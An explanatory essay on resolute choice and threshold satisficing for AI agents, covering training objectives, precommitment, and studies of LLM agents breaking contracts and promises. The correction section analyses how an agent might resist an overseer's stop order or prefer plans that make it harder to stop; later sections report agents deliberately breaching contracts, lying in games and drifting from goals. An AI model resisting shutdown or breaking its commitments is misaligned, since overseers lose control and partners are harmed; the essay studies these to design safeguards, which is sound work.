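An agent whose abilities grow has a further reason to doubt its early plans. Macé and colleagues worry that AI systems racing to commit first would settle on plans before thinking carefully. An agent that committed to a promised value can use a new skill it learns partway through, but an agent that committed to a stored table can't.

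Macé and colleagues suggest that an open-minded agent might still choose to become closed-minded, binding its later self, if reconsidering took a lot of resources, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if others would respond better to a fixed policy. The second reason matters for a satisficer because a more capable later self that reopened the plan could accept building a maximiser. A designer can let new facts reopen a plan without letting the agent revise its threshold or the limits on how it may reach that threshold.

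The same question arises when an AI system has to learn what people want. In a case from the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an agent thinks it equally likely that people value rainbows or puppies, and it will find out which. Rainbows are worth 100 if people want them, and puppies, which are harder to make, are worth 90. The best policy is to make whichever one people turn out to want, which is worth 95 on average, so even an agent bound to its starting beliefs will follow the evidence. But suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the agent would have made if the other were true also counts at full value. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 on average and following the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent makes rainbows whatever it finds out. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 would accept either policy, and would even accept making whichever one people didn't want.

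### Leaving room for correction

The most important event to include in a plan may be a human overseer telling the agent to stop. Suppose the satisficer gets heads and the overseer orders it to stop, and stopping would leave it with nothing. If its plan has no branch for this order, it is still committed to A and its promise of 11. Stopping would break that promise, so the satisficer has a reason to carry on.

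An agent that judges each choice afresh also has a reason to carry on, because carrying on is worth 12, which passes the threshold, and stopping is worth 0, which doesn't. But it can treat the overseer's order as evidence about A. If the order convinces it that A would do harm and is worth −5, it stops. A committed agent that only looks up its next action never considers what the order might imply about A's value.

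Adding the order to the plan with its real payoff isn't enough. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the overseer stops the agent and it gets nothing. Its best plan is then worth 0.95 × 10.5 = 9.975, just below the threshold. If the agent could reduce the chance to 1 in 25, the plan would be worth 10.08, so the agent would strictly prefer a plan that makes it harder to stop.

The designer can avoid this by counting a stop as if it had delivered whatever the agent promised at that point. On heads, stopping then counts as 11. Stopping and A both pass the threshold, so the satisficer is indifferent and its plan can settle the tie in favour of stopping. A maximiser would still prefer A, at 12. On tails, stopping counts as 9, the same as the agent would get by continuing. The real expected value is still 9.975, a small shortfall that the designer has to accept.

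Since an indifferent agent has no reason to protect the overseer's ability to stop it, the branch needs more than this credit:

- It must specify whose orders count and how the agent can check that an order is genuine.
- It must describe how to stop safely, including what to do about unfinished work and any other agents that this one has started.
- It must rule out, throughout the plan, any action that would make an order less likely to arrive or to work.
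- It must cancel the unmet promise, so that the agent doesn't try to make up the loss later.

Overseers may also want to do things that nobody listed, such as changing the agent's goal halfway through. The plan therefore needs a general clause under which any genuine instruction from the overseer reopens it and the overseer decides what happens next. Someone could exploit this clause by forging an order, much as an opponent could exploit Alice. But if the agent obeys a forged order to stop, its owner loses what the task would have earned, while an agent that ignores a genuine one could do far more damage.

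Commitment also has a safety benefit. Suppose that on tails the agent can take a sure 9 or a gamble with an even chance of 40 or −20, which has an expected value of 10. A satisficer that re-evaluates its options at that point strictly prefers the gamble, because 9 is below its threshold. So does one that uses its plan only to break ties. An agent that carries a promised value has to secure only 9 on tails, so it can take the sure 9, and bad luck doesn't push it into taking greater risks.

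This benefit also depends on what the plan covers. If the sure prize on tails turns out to be 6, an agent that still holds a promise of 9 has the same reason to gamble. A designer who can't anticipate everything should put the branch for stopping first, because an overseer who can stop the agent can also step in before it gambles. If an agent doesn't gamble after bad luck but ignores its overseer, the overseer can't correct it when its plan is wrong.

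## Could training produce an agent that keeps its plans?

The designer in these examples writes the agent's rules directly. Developers of current AI systems mostly shape behaviour through training, so whether they could build a resolute satisficer depends partly on what training rewards.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. One complete run is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is its return. The usual goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return. Many methods estimate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the agent's internal settings would raise the average fastest, then adjust the settings slightly in that direction and repeat.

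### Two objectives that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer wants an agent for which a return of $t$ is enough. The agent's return in an episode is $G$, and its average over many episodes is $E[G]$. The developer could cap each return at $t$ and maximise the average of the capped returns, $E[\min(G, t)]$, or average the returns first and penalise only the shortfall of that average, $\max(0, t - E[G])$. In code, the two objectives may differ only in the order of two operations.

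The first section showed that an agent that caps each outcome before averaging is an ordinary maximiser and has no trouble with plans. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats satisficing as maximising the expected value of a capped return. Penalising the amount by which the average return falls below a threshold $t$ instead produces a threshold satisficer, because every policy that averages at least $t$ gets the same perfect score.

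The two objectives can favour opposite choices. Suppose $t$ is 10 and tails still pays 9, but on heads the agent now chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble with an even chance of 20 or 4. The gamble is worth 12 on average, but only 7 once each prize is capped at 10. Capped training therefore favours the sure 10, since the overall capped average is 9.5 with the sure 10 and 8 with the gamble. Shortfall training uses the uncapped averages, which are 9.5 with the sure 10 and 10.5 with the gamble, so the agent learns to gamble at least half the time to bring its average to at least 10.

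A developer can also get the capped objective by accident. If they estimate the average from a single episode, the estimate is that episode's return, and the two formulas are identical.

Shortfall penalties are common in research on safe reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises reward while keeping some average cost within a limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that applies only while the agent exceeds the limit. *CSPO* (2026) describes such penalty functions in general as zero whenever the constraint holds. The agents in these systems keep maximising reward after the penalty disappears. An agent whose whole objective was to meet the threshold would be a threshold satisficer.

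### What happens once the threshold is met

In the coin example, a policy that takes B on heads with probability $q$ averages $10.5 - q$, as before. While $q$ is above 1/2, the average is below 10 and shortfall training pushes $q$ down. At 1/2 the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so training stops. An agent that starts at 0.9 ends at about 1/2, and an agent that starts at 0.2 stays at 0.2.

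Neither agent has learned to carry out the plan "A on heads". The one that stops at 1/2 departs from that plan half the time, and its policy only just meets the threshold. If tails later pays 8.8 instead of 9, the policy is worth 9.9, which is below the threshold.

In practice training doesn't stop so cleanly, because the developer can only estimate the average. Suppose the agent always takes A and the developer averages four episodes at a time. The average falls below 10 whenever at most one of the four tosses lands heads, which happens 5 times in 16, and those batches still push the agent towards A. With a hundred episodes per batch, the average falls below 10 only when 33 or fewer tosses land heads, which happens less than once in 2,000 batches. A more accurate estimate therefore puts less pressure on the agent to keep a margin.

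Any secondary goal uses up the margin. Suppose B takes less effort, and training adds a small bonus of 0.4 whenever the agent takes it. The bonus is worth $0.2q$ on average, so the agent raises $q$ until the penalty stops it. If the penalty is proportional to the shortfall, with a coefficient above 0.2, $q$ settles at exactly 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a large enough finite coefficient makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the shortfall, typically need an infinitely large coefficient. In the coin example, a squared penalty with a coefficient of 1 leaves $q$ at 0.6 and the policy's expected value at 9.9. A coefficient of 10 raises that value to 9.99, which is still below the threshold.

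A developer can restore the margin by training to a higher threshold than the one that matters. With a training threshold of 10.4, $q$ has to fall to 0.1. The developer could also have the agent state its plan first and reward it for following the plan, but this gives the agent a reason to state vague plans.

### What whole-episode training favours

Shortfall training averages over tails as well as heads, so it evaluates a policy ex ante. The agent gets credit for taking A on heads only if its average over all episodes is below 10. A resolute satisficer needs this kind of training, because the 9 on tails then counts against B even when the coin lands heads. Applying the threshold at every node would instead train a naive satisficer.

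But training selects for behaviour, and different ways of choosing can produce the same behaviour. One agent might learn to follow the policy that was good from the start, while another might learn to look for anything worth at least 10 at each step. The first section showed that a satisficer needs no commitment when every node offers an option worth at least $t$. On training tasks like that, an agent that reassesses its options at each step gets a perfect score, so training can't distinguish it from a resolute one. The two behave differently only on tasks where some node lacks such an option.

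The developer therefore has to include such tasks and score them separately. Suppose one training episode in ten is the coin example and the others yield 12. An agent that always takes B on heads averages 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 11.75 across all episodes. This is above 10, so shortfall training doesn't change the agent.

An agent that replans during an episode can depart from a good policy even after suitable training. Many AI agents reason in writing before each action. If an agent starts that reasoning from the remaining options and a stated goal of "at least 10", it will conclude that B is good enough. Training discourages this reasoning on tasks where it lowered the average too far, but the agent may reason the same way on a task that looks different.

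### Precommitment in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train agents on unusual objectives face the same clash between earlier and later judgments. They call a policy that is best when judged from the start a precommitment policy. A time-consistent policy is one the agent would still choose at each later point. Chong and colleagues trace the problem back to Strotz's model of consumers who overvalue the near future.

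*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) uses an example of this kind. An agent can have $1 at time $t$ or $1.10 one step later, and it divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay. At $t = 0$ it takes the $1, since $1.10 one step later is worth only $0.55 to it. When the choice is 365 steps away, it prefers to wait for the $1.10, but if it restarts its clock when that step arrives, it takes the $1. The paper instead lets the policy depend on the time since the start and on the reward collected so far. The resulting agent keeps judging by its original objective, and it outperformed a method that ignored elapsed time.

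Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst half, raises a similar problem. Suppose a fair coin gives an agent 0 on tails and 10 on heads, and the agent can then take a sure 4 or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 10. It wants to maximize the average of the worst half of its possible totals. Before the flip, the worst half consists of the outcomes on tails, so the agent should plan to gamble after tails, which gives an average of 5 instead of 4. But after tails, it would consider only the worst half of the gamble, which is 0, and switch to the sure 4.

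In the remedy Bäuerle and Ott found in 2011, the agent picks a target at the start, here 10, and minimises its expected shortfall from that target. After tails it still needs 10, so the sure 4 leaves it 6 short, while the gamble leaves it 5 short on average, and it gambles as planned. With the remaining target included in its state, the agent is an ordinary maximiser of a capped return. It would depart from its plan only if it chose a new target after the toss.

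Recent papers build on this enlarged state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes the extra number as encoding everything the agent needs from its history, though training is harder because rewards in the enlarged problem are sparse. In an example from *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), a policy that uses an earlier state reaches a CVaR of 0.75, while every policy that ignores history gets 0.5. Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to reach different target scores in the video game Pong, using the extra number to set the target.

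However, the agent has to keep track of the right quantity. Some methods store a changing risk level instead of the accumulated reward. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that no single policy of this kind is best at every risk level, and concludes that the standard way of training one is structurally flawed. CVaR training also has a weakness much like the satisficer's. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) explains that the usual gradient gives no weight to episodes above the cut-off, and that it can vanish when the bad outcomes in a sample are all the same.

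A threshold satisficer that faces a single toss has to keep track of the promised value of 11 described earlier, rather than its accumulated reward. On heads, that reward is still zero whether tails would have given 9 or 10.

The problem is easier if the agent faces many tosses in one run and its goal is an average over that run. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study a learner that must keep a long-run average above a limit. A learner that always takes the most rewarding action may break the limit, so they add the violation so far to its state. In the coin example, the agent would track a running deficit. Each tails adds 1, each A subtracts 2, and each B leaves it unchanged. The penalty is zero while there is a surplus and grows with the deficit. An agent with a deficit has an ordinary reason to take A, because it is making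 up for 9s it actually received.

Other systems keep a budget in the same way. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that an agent can solve a constrained problem one step at a time if its state includes the remaining budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains multi-turn agents to limit their chance of overspending for each possible starting budget.

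A developer could avoid the clash by requiring every run to meet the limit, instead of the average over runs. A policy that satisfies this rule at the start also satisfies it at every later point. Haviv favoured this rule, but Chong and colleagues point out that it would leave no acceptable policy in his own example. The same is true of the coin example, because tails gives 9 whatever the agent does.

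### Where the commitment could be

Many current agents run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly picking a likely next word. An agent's commitment to a plan could be in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), in a written plan in its context (the text it is working from), or in a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect.

An agent with a commitment in its weights has a trained habit of keeping plans. It needs no reminder, and nobody can delete the commitment by editing a file. But the habit may not extend to situations unlike those in training. An agent that learned to take A after coin tosses may not see that a delayed shipment puts it in the same position. Further training for some other purpose can also weaken the habit, and nobody can tell whether it has by reading the weights.

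A written plan is easy to inspect and change, and it can cover a situation the agent never met in training. It fails if the text disappears or the agent reads it differently later. Long tasks can outgrow the context, so the agent has to work from a summary. If the summary keeps "the target is 10" but drops "heads has to deliver at least 11", an agent that follows it faithfully may take B. Even when the full text survives, the wording matters. "Take A on heads" is hard to misread, but an agent could read "prefer A where possible" as permission to take B when B is more convenient.

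An external program can enforce a plan whether or not the agent is willing to keep it. In the coin example, it could reject any action on heads worth less than 11. This is closer to tying Odysseus to the mast than to resolve, and it works only as well as the program's checks. The safety filter in *FAITH* (2026) uses a single harm function that gives each state a number and treats positive numbers as unsafe, so it can't respond to a harm that the function doesn't measure. A program that blocks B might still let the agent take A and then trade it for 10 elsewhere. It might also rely on the agent's own estimate of what an action is worth.

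A filter that can only reject actions also has to act before the agent reaches a state where every remaining action breaks the plan. *FAITH* distinguishes between states from which some policy can stay safe indefinitely and states from which none can.

The three can back each other up. If the agent departs from its plan at 1% of its choices and the program catches nine in ten departures, uncaught departures occur at only 0.1% of choices, provided that the program is equally likely to catch any departure. But if the agent and the program rely on the same faulty summary of the plan, the program catches none of the departures that the summary causes.

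### How many departures a plan can survive

Small error rates add up over a long plan. If the agent departs from its plan with probability $p$ at each choice, and its errors are independent, it gets through $n$ choices without departing with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Chance of departing at each choice | Share of 200-choice plans with no departure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.005% | 99% |

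The last row means one departure in 20,000 choices. But errors are often not independent. Suppose the agent departs at every choice in 1% of runs and keeps to its plan in all the others. It still departs at 1% of its choices overall, but 99% of its plans survive. Errors can also spread if an agent sees a departure in its own record and treats it as a precedent.

Only some departures from a plan are harmful. If ten of the 200 choices offer a worse alternative that a satisficer would accept, an agent with a 1% error rate avoids all the harmful departures 90% of the time. Even a harmful departure needn't bring the plan below the threshold, since the threshold applies to an average. Suppose an agent faces the coin toss 400 times and wants an expected total of at least 4,000. It makes about 200 choices, and always taking A gives it 4,200. A 1% error rate lowers the expected total by 200 × 0.01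 × 2 = 4, to 4,196. The agent's policy is still well above the threshold, even though the agent follows its whole plan without a departure only about 13% of the time.

If the agent faces one more choice, where departing from the plan would lose 20,000, a 1% error rate lowers the expected total by another 200, to 3,996. At a 0.1% error rate, the total stays near 4,180. A developer with limited checks should therefore put them on the few choices where a departure would cause a very large loss, and can tolerate random slips elsewhere. A consistent lean towards the poorer option does more harm than random slips, since an agent that takes B on every heads ends up with 3,800.

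### Next-word prediction and stable preferences

Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models have a deeper problem, because picking a likely continuation is a different task from picking the best action. Suppose a model treats the following rankings of three options as possible answers to questions about its preferences.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
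|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.4 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.2 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.2 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between X and Y, the model picks X because rankings with X above Y have a total probability of 0.6. The same calculation leads it to pick Y over Z and Z over X. These preferences are circular, like those of the person with the opera ticket, so a trader who asked the three questions in separate conversations could charge for each swap. Goldstein thinks more computing power won't solve this, since good predictors of varied text remain uncertain about the next word. He suggests that people might use such trades to take resources from a dangerous AI system.

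A common reply to claims about next-word prediction is that how a system was trained doesn't settle how it works. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a comparison with human brains, which learned partly by predicting their next sensory input, although people doing arithmetic simply follow the steps. This doesn't quite answer Goldstein's argument, which allows for sophisticated processing inside the model and concerns how the model turns probabilities into outputs.

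A better reply is that the cycle requires a lot of uncertainty. If one ranking has a probability above 1/2, every pairwise answer that agrees with it does too, so a model that always gives the most likely answer follows that ranking and never cycles. Goldstein sets aside the later stages of training, such as learning from human ratings, because the model still produces probabilities over words afterwards, but those stages can concentrate the probabilities. A model that samples its answers can still cycle by chance. If it follows the ranking X, Y, Z 99% of the time on each question, the trader completes the circuit about once in a hundred attempts. The cycle is then a matter of error rates, as in the arithmetic above, and not an inevitable result of the architecture.

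Goldstein himself replies that his results apply when each question comes in a separate conversation. Within a single context, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so a capable model can make its later answers agree with them. He compares this to resolute choice, because the agent sticks to what its first choices imply. On this view, the agent belongs to the context rather than the model, and it disappears when a new context replaces the old one.

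For a satisficer, this kind of agency may be enough, because a plan written early in the context can settle the tie between A and B. But Goldstein worries that such an agent might resist having its context replaced, because its successor could have quite different preferences. A resolute satisficer has less reason to resist, because its successor needs only the threshold and the promised value, and can read both from a note saying that heads must deliver at least 11.

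## How well do present AI agents keep to what they planned or agreed?

Several research groups have measured whether AI agents do what they earlier said they would do. An agent can abandon its own plan, break a promise, or disregard a plan that somebody gave it. These failures can occur separately. For example, an agent that plans to break a promise and then breaks it has kept its plan. Resolute choice concerns the agent's own plans, but most of the experiments test whether agents keep promises or follow instructions.

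### A contract to supply food

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, describe ContractSim, the test that comes closest to measuring resolute choice. Two language-model agents negotiate a supply contract in ordinary English and then carry it out. In the main version, a customer with $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer, who starts with $20 or $40 and buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The contract runs for eleven weeks, in which six payment weeks alternate with five production weeks.

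The researchers varied how much could go wrong. In the hardest environments, each ingredient's price is equally likely to be high or low, as little as half of an order may arrive, and up to two units of each ingredient may spoil each production week. The caterer pays for everything it orders, and only the caterer sees the losses. Once the two have signed, they can't renegotiate or talk.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine possible pairings, three times in each of six environments, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in a contract. In the four environments with little or no uncertainty, every pairing's contracts benefited both sides on average. In the two with high uncertainty, this was true of only three pairings in one and seven in the other. A simple bargaining program that starts with a high demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches tended to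 do better than the models, and its lead grew with the uncertainty.

The models also left out contingency clauses, which, like extra branches in a plan, set out what happens if something goes wrong. For example, a clause might let the caterer make up a shortfall the following week, or let the customer deduct missing dishes from the next payment. When the researchers prompted the models to include such clauses, the models did, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil.

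### Breaches that pay and breaches that don't

To test how well the models keep contracts, separately from how well they negotiate them, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves. Each model played the customer or the caterer against a computer program that honours the contract until the other side breaks it. The standard prompt told the models only to maximise their own utility. The table shows the share of contracts that each model broke without provocation and what it earned on average. The last row shows the results for the program playing the same role.

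| Agent | Breaches as customer | Customer's utility | Breaches as caterer | Caterer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 347.1 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 355.8 | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 366.1 | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Honouring program | 0% | 343.8 | 2.8% | 49.0 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. It still met its obligations in 83% of weeks, about what one would expect from a customer that skips one payment in six. It therefore looks much more reliable when judged by weeks rather than by whole contracts.

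Some of the breaches were profitable and others were failures. Sajja and colleagues also calculated what each agent earned without the gains from its breaches. Excluding those gains lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's average as a customer from 366.1 to 335.9, so its breaches earned it about 30. Gemini 3.6 Flash's average as a caterer falls only from 40.7 to 39.5, and it earned less than the program that honoured the same contracts.

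The agents' written reasoning also suggests that many breaches were deliberate. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the reasoning behind each agent's first breach and classified 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the caterers'. In the remaining cases, caterers ran out of ingredients or cash, failed to act on their own stated plan, or misread the contract. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and the model classified each case only once. But difficulty can't explain most of the breaches, because the breach rate stayed high even when the contracts became much easier to fulfil.

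One caterer, running on Claude Opus 5, delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then stopped. A contract that is profitable on average can include stretches that lose money, just as the plan in the coin example is good enough as a whole but has a branch that isn't. Unlike the agent in that example, the caterer strictly preferred to stop. The first section showed that such departures raise the value of the whole plan when nobody predicts them, and the caterers running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did earn more than the program.

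When the researchers' prompts told the models not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner repeatedly, breach rates fell from between 16% and 90% to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models could therefore have honoured many of the contracts they broke. But they earned less utility under these prompts. The customers' earnings fell towards the program's, and the caterers' fell well below it. The program honoured the same contracts and still earned 49.0, so the caterers' losses reflect a lack of skill as well as the effect of keeping their contracts. An agent that complies because its prompt forbids a breach is following an instruction, which isn't evidence that it would keep a commitment of its own.

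An agent can also keep its side of a contract for too long. As a caterer whose customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing, while Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 on average before it gave up. A program that kept delivering until it could no longer afford to do so lost 28.4.

### Why a resolute agent would honour the contract

The paper's appendix uses McClennen's theory to argue that honouring a contract can be rational even if the partners will never meet again. Suppose a customer gains 60 and a caterer gains 50 if both honour their contract, and both get 0 without one. If the customer takes the food and withholds $80, the customer gets 140 and the caterer loses 30.

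Suppose also that the caterer knows the customer's plan before signing. If the customer plans to withhold the $80, the caterer refuses to sign, because no contract is better than losing 30, and the customer gets 0. If the customer plans to pay, the caterer signs and the customer gets 60. A resolute customer therefore plans to pay, and then pays, although by that point withholding the money would give it 140. A customer that reconsidered at that point would withhold the money, and a caterer that foresaw this wouldn't sign.

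The caterer might cheat too, so a second theorem concerns a customer that plans to pay only while the caterer delivers. A caterer that knows this plan does better by delivering than by taking the first payment and stopping. This protects the customer from the kind of loss Claude Opus 5 suffered with the customer that never paid.

Sajja and colleagues point out that neither theorem rules out small breaches. One of their contracts ends with a payment of $6. If the customer withholds only that, it gets 66 and the caterer gets 44. The caterer would sign even if it knew this would happen, so a resolute customer that maximises utility would plan to withhold the $6. Conditional payment also has a gap, because if the caterer cheats in the last production week, the customer has little left to withhold.

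Repeated dealing can close the first gap. Suppose the caterer notices every breach and never deals with the customer again after one. By withholding $6, the customer gains 6 once and gives up 60 on every later contract. This is worth doing only if the customer values each contract less than 1/11 as much as the one before it. Repeated dealing prevents the larger breach, in which the customer gains 80 by withholding the money, only if the customer values each contract at least 4/7 as much as the one before.

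The theorems depend on the other side knowing the plan, but in the experiments the programs couldn't see what the models intended, and the contracts were already in force when the models took over. In that position, a utility-maximising agent would plan to withhold the last payment, and a resolute agent would carry out that plan. The paper concludes that the models broke contracts when convenient "instead of resolutely following through". The breach rates show that the models didn't treat the contract as binding, but they don't by themselves show a lack of resolve.

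A threshold satisficer would find it easier than a maximiser to honour the contract. Suppose its threshold is 50 and the caterer knows its plan. Planning to pay is worth 60, which passes, and planning to withhold the $80 is worth 0, which doesn't. Once the food has arrived, paying is worth 60 and withholding is worth 140, so both pass. The satisficer only has to break a tie in favour of its plan, whereas a maximiser has to act against its preference. The same is true for any threshold above 0 and up to 60. With a threshold of 100, only withholding would pass once the food had arrived, so the satisficer would also have to act against its preference to honour the contract.

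### Promises in games

Two studies by largely the same researchers test promises in simpler settings. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six well-known games, played in groups of three to five. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. The researchers assigned the model an announcement, showed it what the other players had announced, and asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases.

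A departure wasn't always selfish. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless somebody pays a cost. If nobody has announced that they will volunteer, a player that breaks its word and volunteers helps itself and the others. The researchers also had a model read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures. Most of the nine models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This suggests that they worked out the best move from the payoffs, much as a naive chooser would. But the announcement wasn't the model's own, so the model had no plan to abandon.

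In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds at a time. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose an action. From the private plans, the researchers could tell whether an agent that broke its word had intended to from the start.

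Agents that broke their announcements had usually planned to. In the games where they broke them most often, more than 90% of the breaches matched the agent's private plan. The rate of broken announcements varied greatly from game to game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3% in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game and 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

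The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of the breaches matched the private plan. In 27.9% of all cases, the agent planned one action, announced it, and then did something else. This is the closest result in these experiments to an agent abandoning its own plan. But the classification compared only the intended action with the final one, although the prompt had also asked each agent how it would react to the other players' announcements. If an agent wrote "I will volunteer unless somebody else does" and then didn't volunteer because another player had announced they would, it followed its plan but would be classified as departing from it.

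Agents can break fewer promises without cooperating more. In groups of one Claude Opus 4.6 agent and four GPT-5.2 agents, or the reverse, both models began the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they still ordered the expensive dish but now announced it. Llama 4 Maverick, playing against copies of itself, announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one almost every time. It broke its word in 98.4% of cases, but everyone in the group did better than if they had all ordered the expensive dish.

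Llama 4 Maverick did badly among other models. It tended to treat their announcements as binding. As the only Llama agent among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 a round, while they averaged 2.62. The conditional plan in ContractSim is meant to avoid this risk.

Neither study tests memory. In *When Agents Lie*, the prompt for the final choice repeated the agent's private plan and its announcement, so an agent that departed from either one still had access to it. The researchers also warn that a written plan may not reflect the processing that produced the choice.

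### Plans and goals in long tasks

Memory matters more when an agent works for hours. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that lets a language model fix reported software faults, across four models and eight variations of the plan in the agent's instructions. Without a plan, the agents fell back on working habits from their training, which were often incomplete. A standard plan helped them fix more faults, and repeating the plan at intervals reduced violations of it and helped them fix still more.

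This tests instruction-following, because the researchers supplied the plan. But the effect of the reminders suggests that some violations happened because the agents lost track of the plan, and a resolute agent could lose track of its own plan in the same way. The agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so an agent that follows its plan more faithfully doesn't necessarily do better.

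*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) tries to score whether agents follow their own plans. It gives a model the complete record of a run and asks it to find the agent's first plan, judge how well the agent followed it, and do the same for any later plan. This is reasonable for tasks where new information makes an agent replan, but less suitable for a threshold satisficer. Suppose the satisficer writes "take A on heads", gets heads, writes a new plan to take B, and takes it. The new plan was unjustified because the first plan already covered heads. But the satisficer's actions match its latest plan, so a judge could score it well unless the judge also asked whether anything had happened to justify the change.

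An agent can also lose sight of the goal its plan serves. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away over time from the goal in its instructions. The researchers measured how far agents departed from a neutral baseline when they faced competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means to the first. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). All the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and when their surroundings pushed them towards another goal.

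More recent agents resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded stocks for a fictional hedge fund and were meant to maximise its profits. Recent models mostly kept to that goal even under pressure. But when the researchers started them from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often kept drifting. Departures in a record can therefore act as precedents, as the previous section suggested.

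However, an agent can keep its goal and still abandon its plan. The satisficer that takes B on heads hasn't drifted, since its goal is still to find an option worth at least 10, and B is one. An agent could therefore score perfectly on a test of goal drift and still have the failure that resolute choice is supposed to repair. *Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that agents become more able to deceive or manipulate people as they get better at pursuing a goal steadily over a long task.

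### How economists sort people

Economists have more direct ways of testing whether someone is naive, sophisticated or resolute. In 2009, John Hey and Gianna Lotito published an experiment designed to sort people into these three types. This is difficult because an experimenter sees people's choices but not their plans, and different types can make the same choices. People who maximise expected utility choose the same way whichever type they are, so the experimenter must first identify people who violate independence.

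The independence money pump can test whether a person is sophisticated, naive or resolute. A sophisticated person pays the trader to go away, a naive one later accepts the swap, and a resolute one declines both offers. The experimenter has to ask about the person's preferences separately, because someone who always preferred the gamble to the sure prize would also decline both offers. This method assumes that answering those questions first doesn't change how the person behaves in the sequence.

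That assumption is easier to satisfy with a language model than with a person, because the researcher can ask each question in a new context. But none of the studies above asked a model to rank gambles before and after a chance event, or checked whether its preferences reversed. ContractSim includes chance events, but its agents start from a contract that somebody else wrote.

### A test for a threshold satisficer

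Also, none of these studies trained an agent to accept any option above a threshold, let it adopt a plan, and then offered it a worse option that was also above the threshold. An experimenter could run this test by making two small changes to the coin example. The agent can take a sure 9.8 instead of tossing the coin, and B takes slightly less work than A, so an agent with no reason to choose A will choose B. The experimenter runs one version where tails pays 9 and another where it pays 10, with the threshold at 10 in both.

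| Agent | Tails pays 9 | Tails pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | tosses, takes A | tosses, takes A |
| Naive satisficer | tosses, takes B | tosses, takes B |
| Sophisticated satisficer | takes the sure 9.8 | tosses, takes B |
| Resolute satisficer | tosses, takes A | tosses, takes B |

With tails at 10, tossing and taking B on heads is worth exactly 10, so a satisficer of any type can choose the easier option. With tails at 9, the same choice is worth only 9.5. Only the resolute satisficer tosses the coin in both versions and changes what it takes on heads. Both versions are necessary because the maximiser behaves exactly like the resolute satisficer when tails is at 9. An experimenter would have to run each version many times, since a satisficer that breaks ties at random will sometimes take A by luck.

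The agent should also write its own plan before the toss, so that the test doesn't measure obedience to the experimenter. The experimenter could leave that plan in view in some runs when the agent chooses and remove it in others. If the agent takes B only when the plan is missing, it has a memory problem that a note would fix. But if it takes B even with the plan in view, it isn't treating the plan as a reason to choose A.
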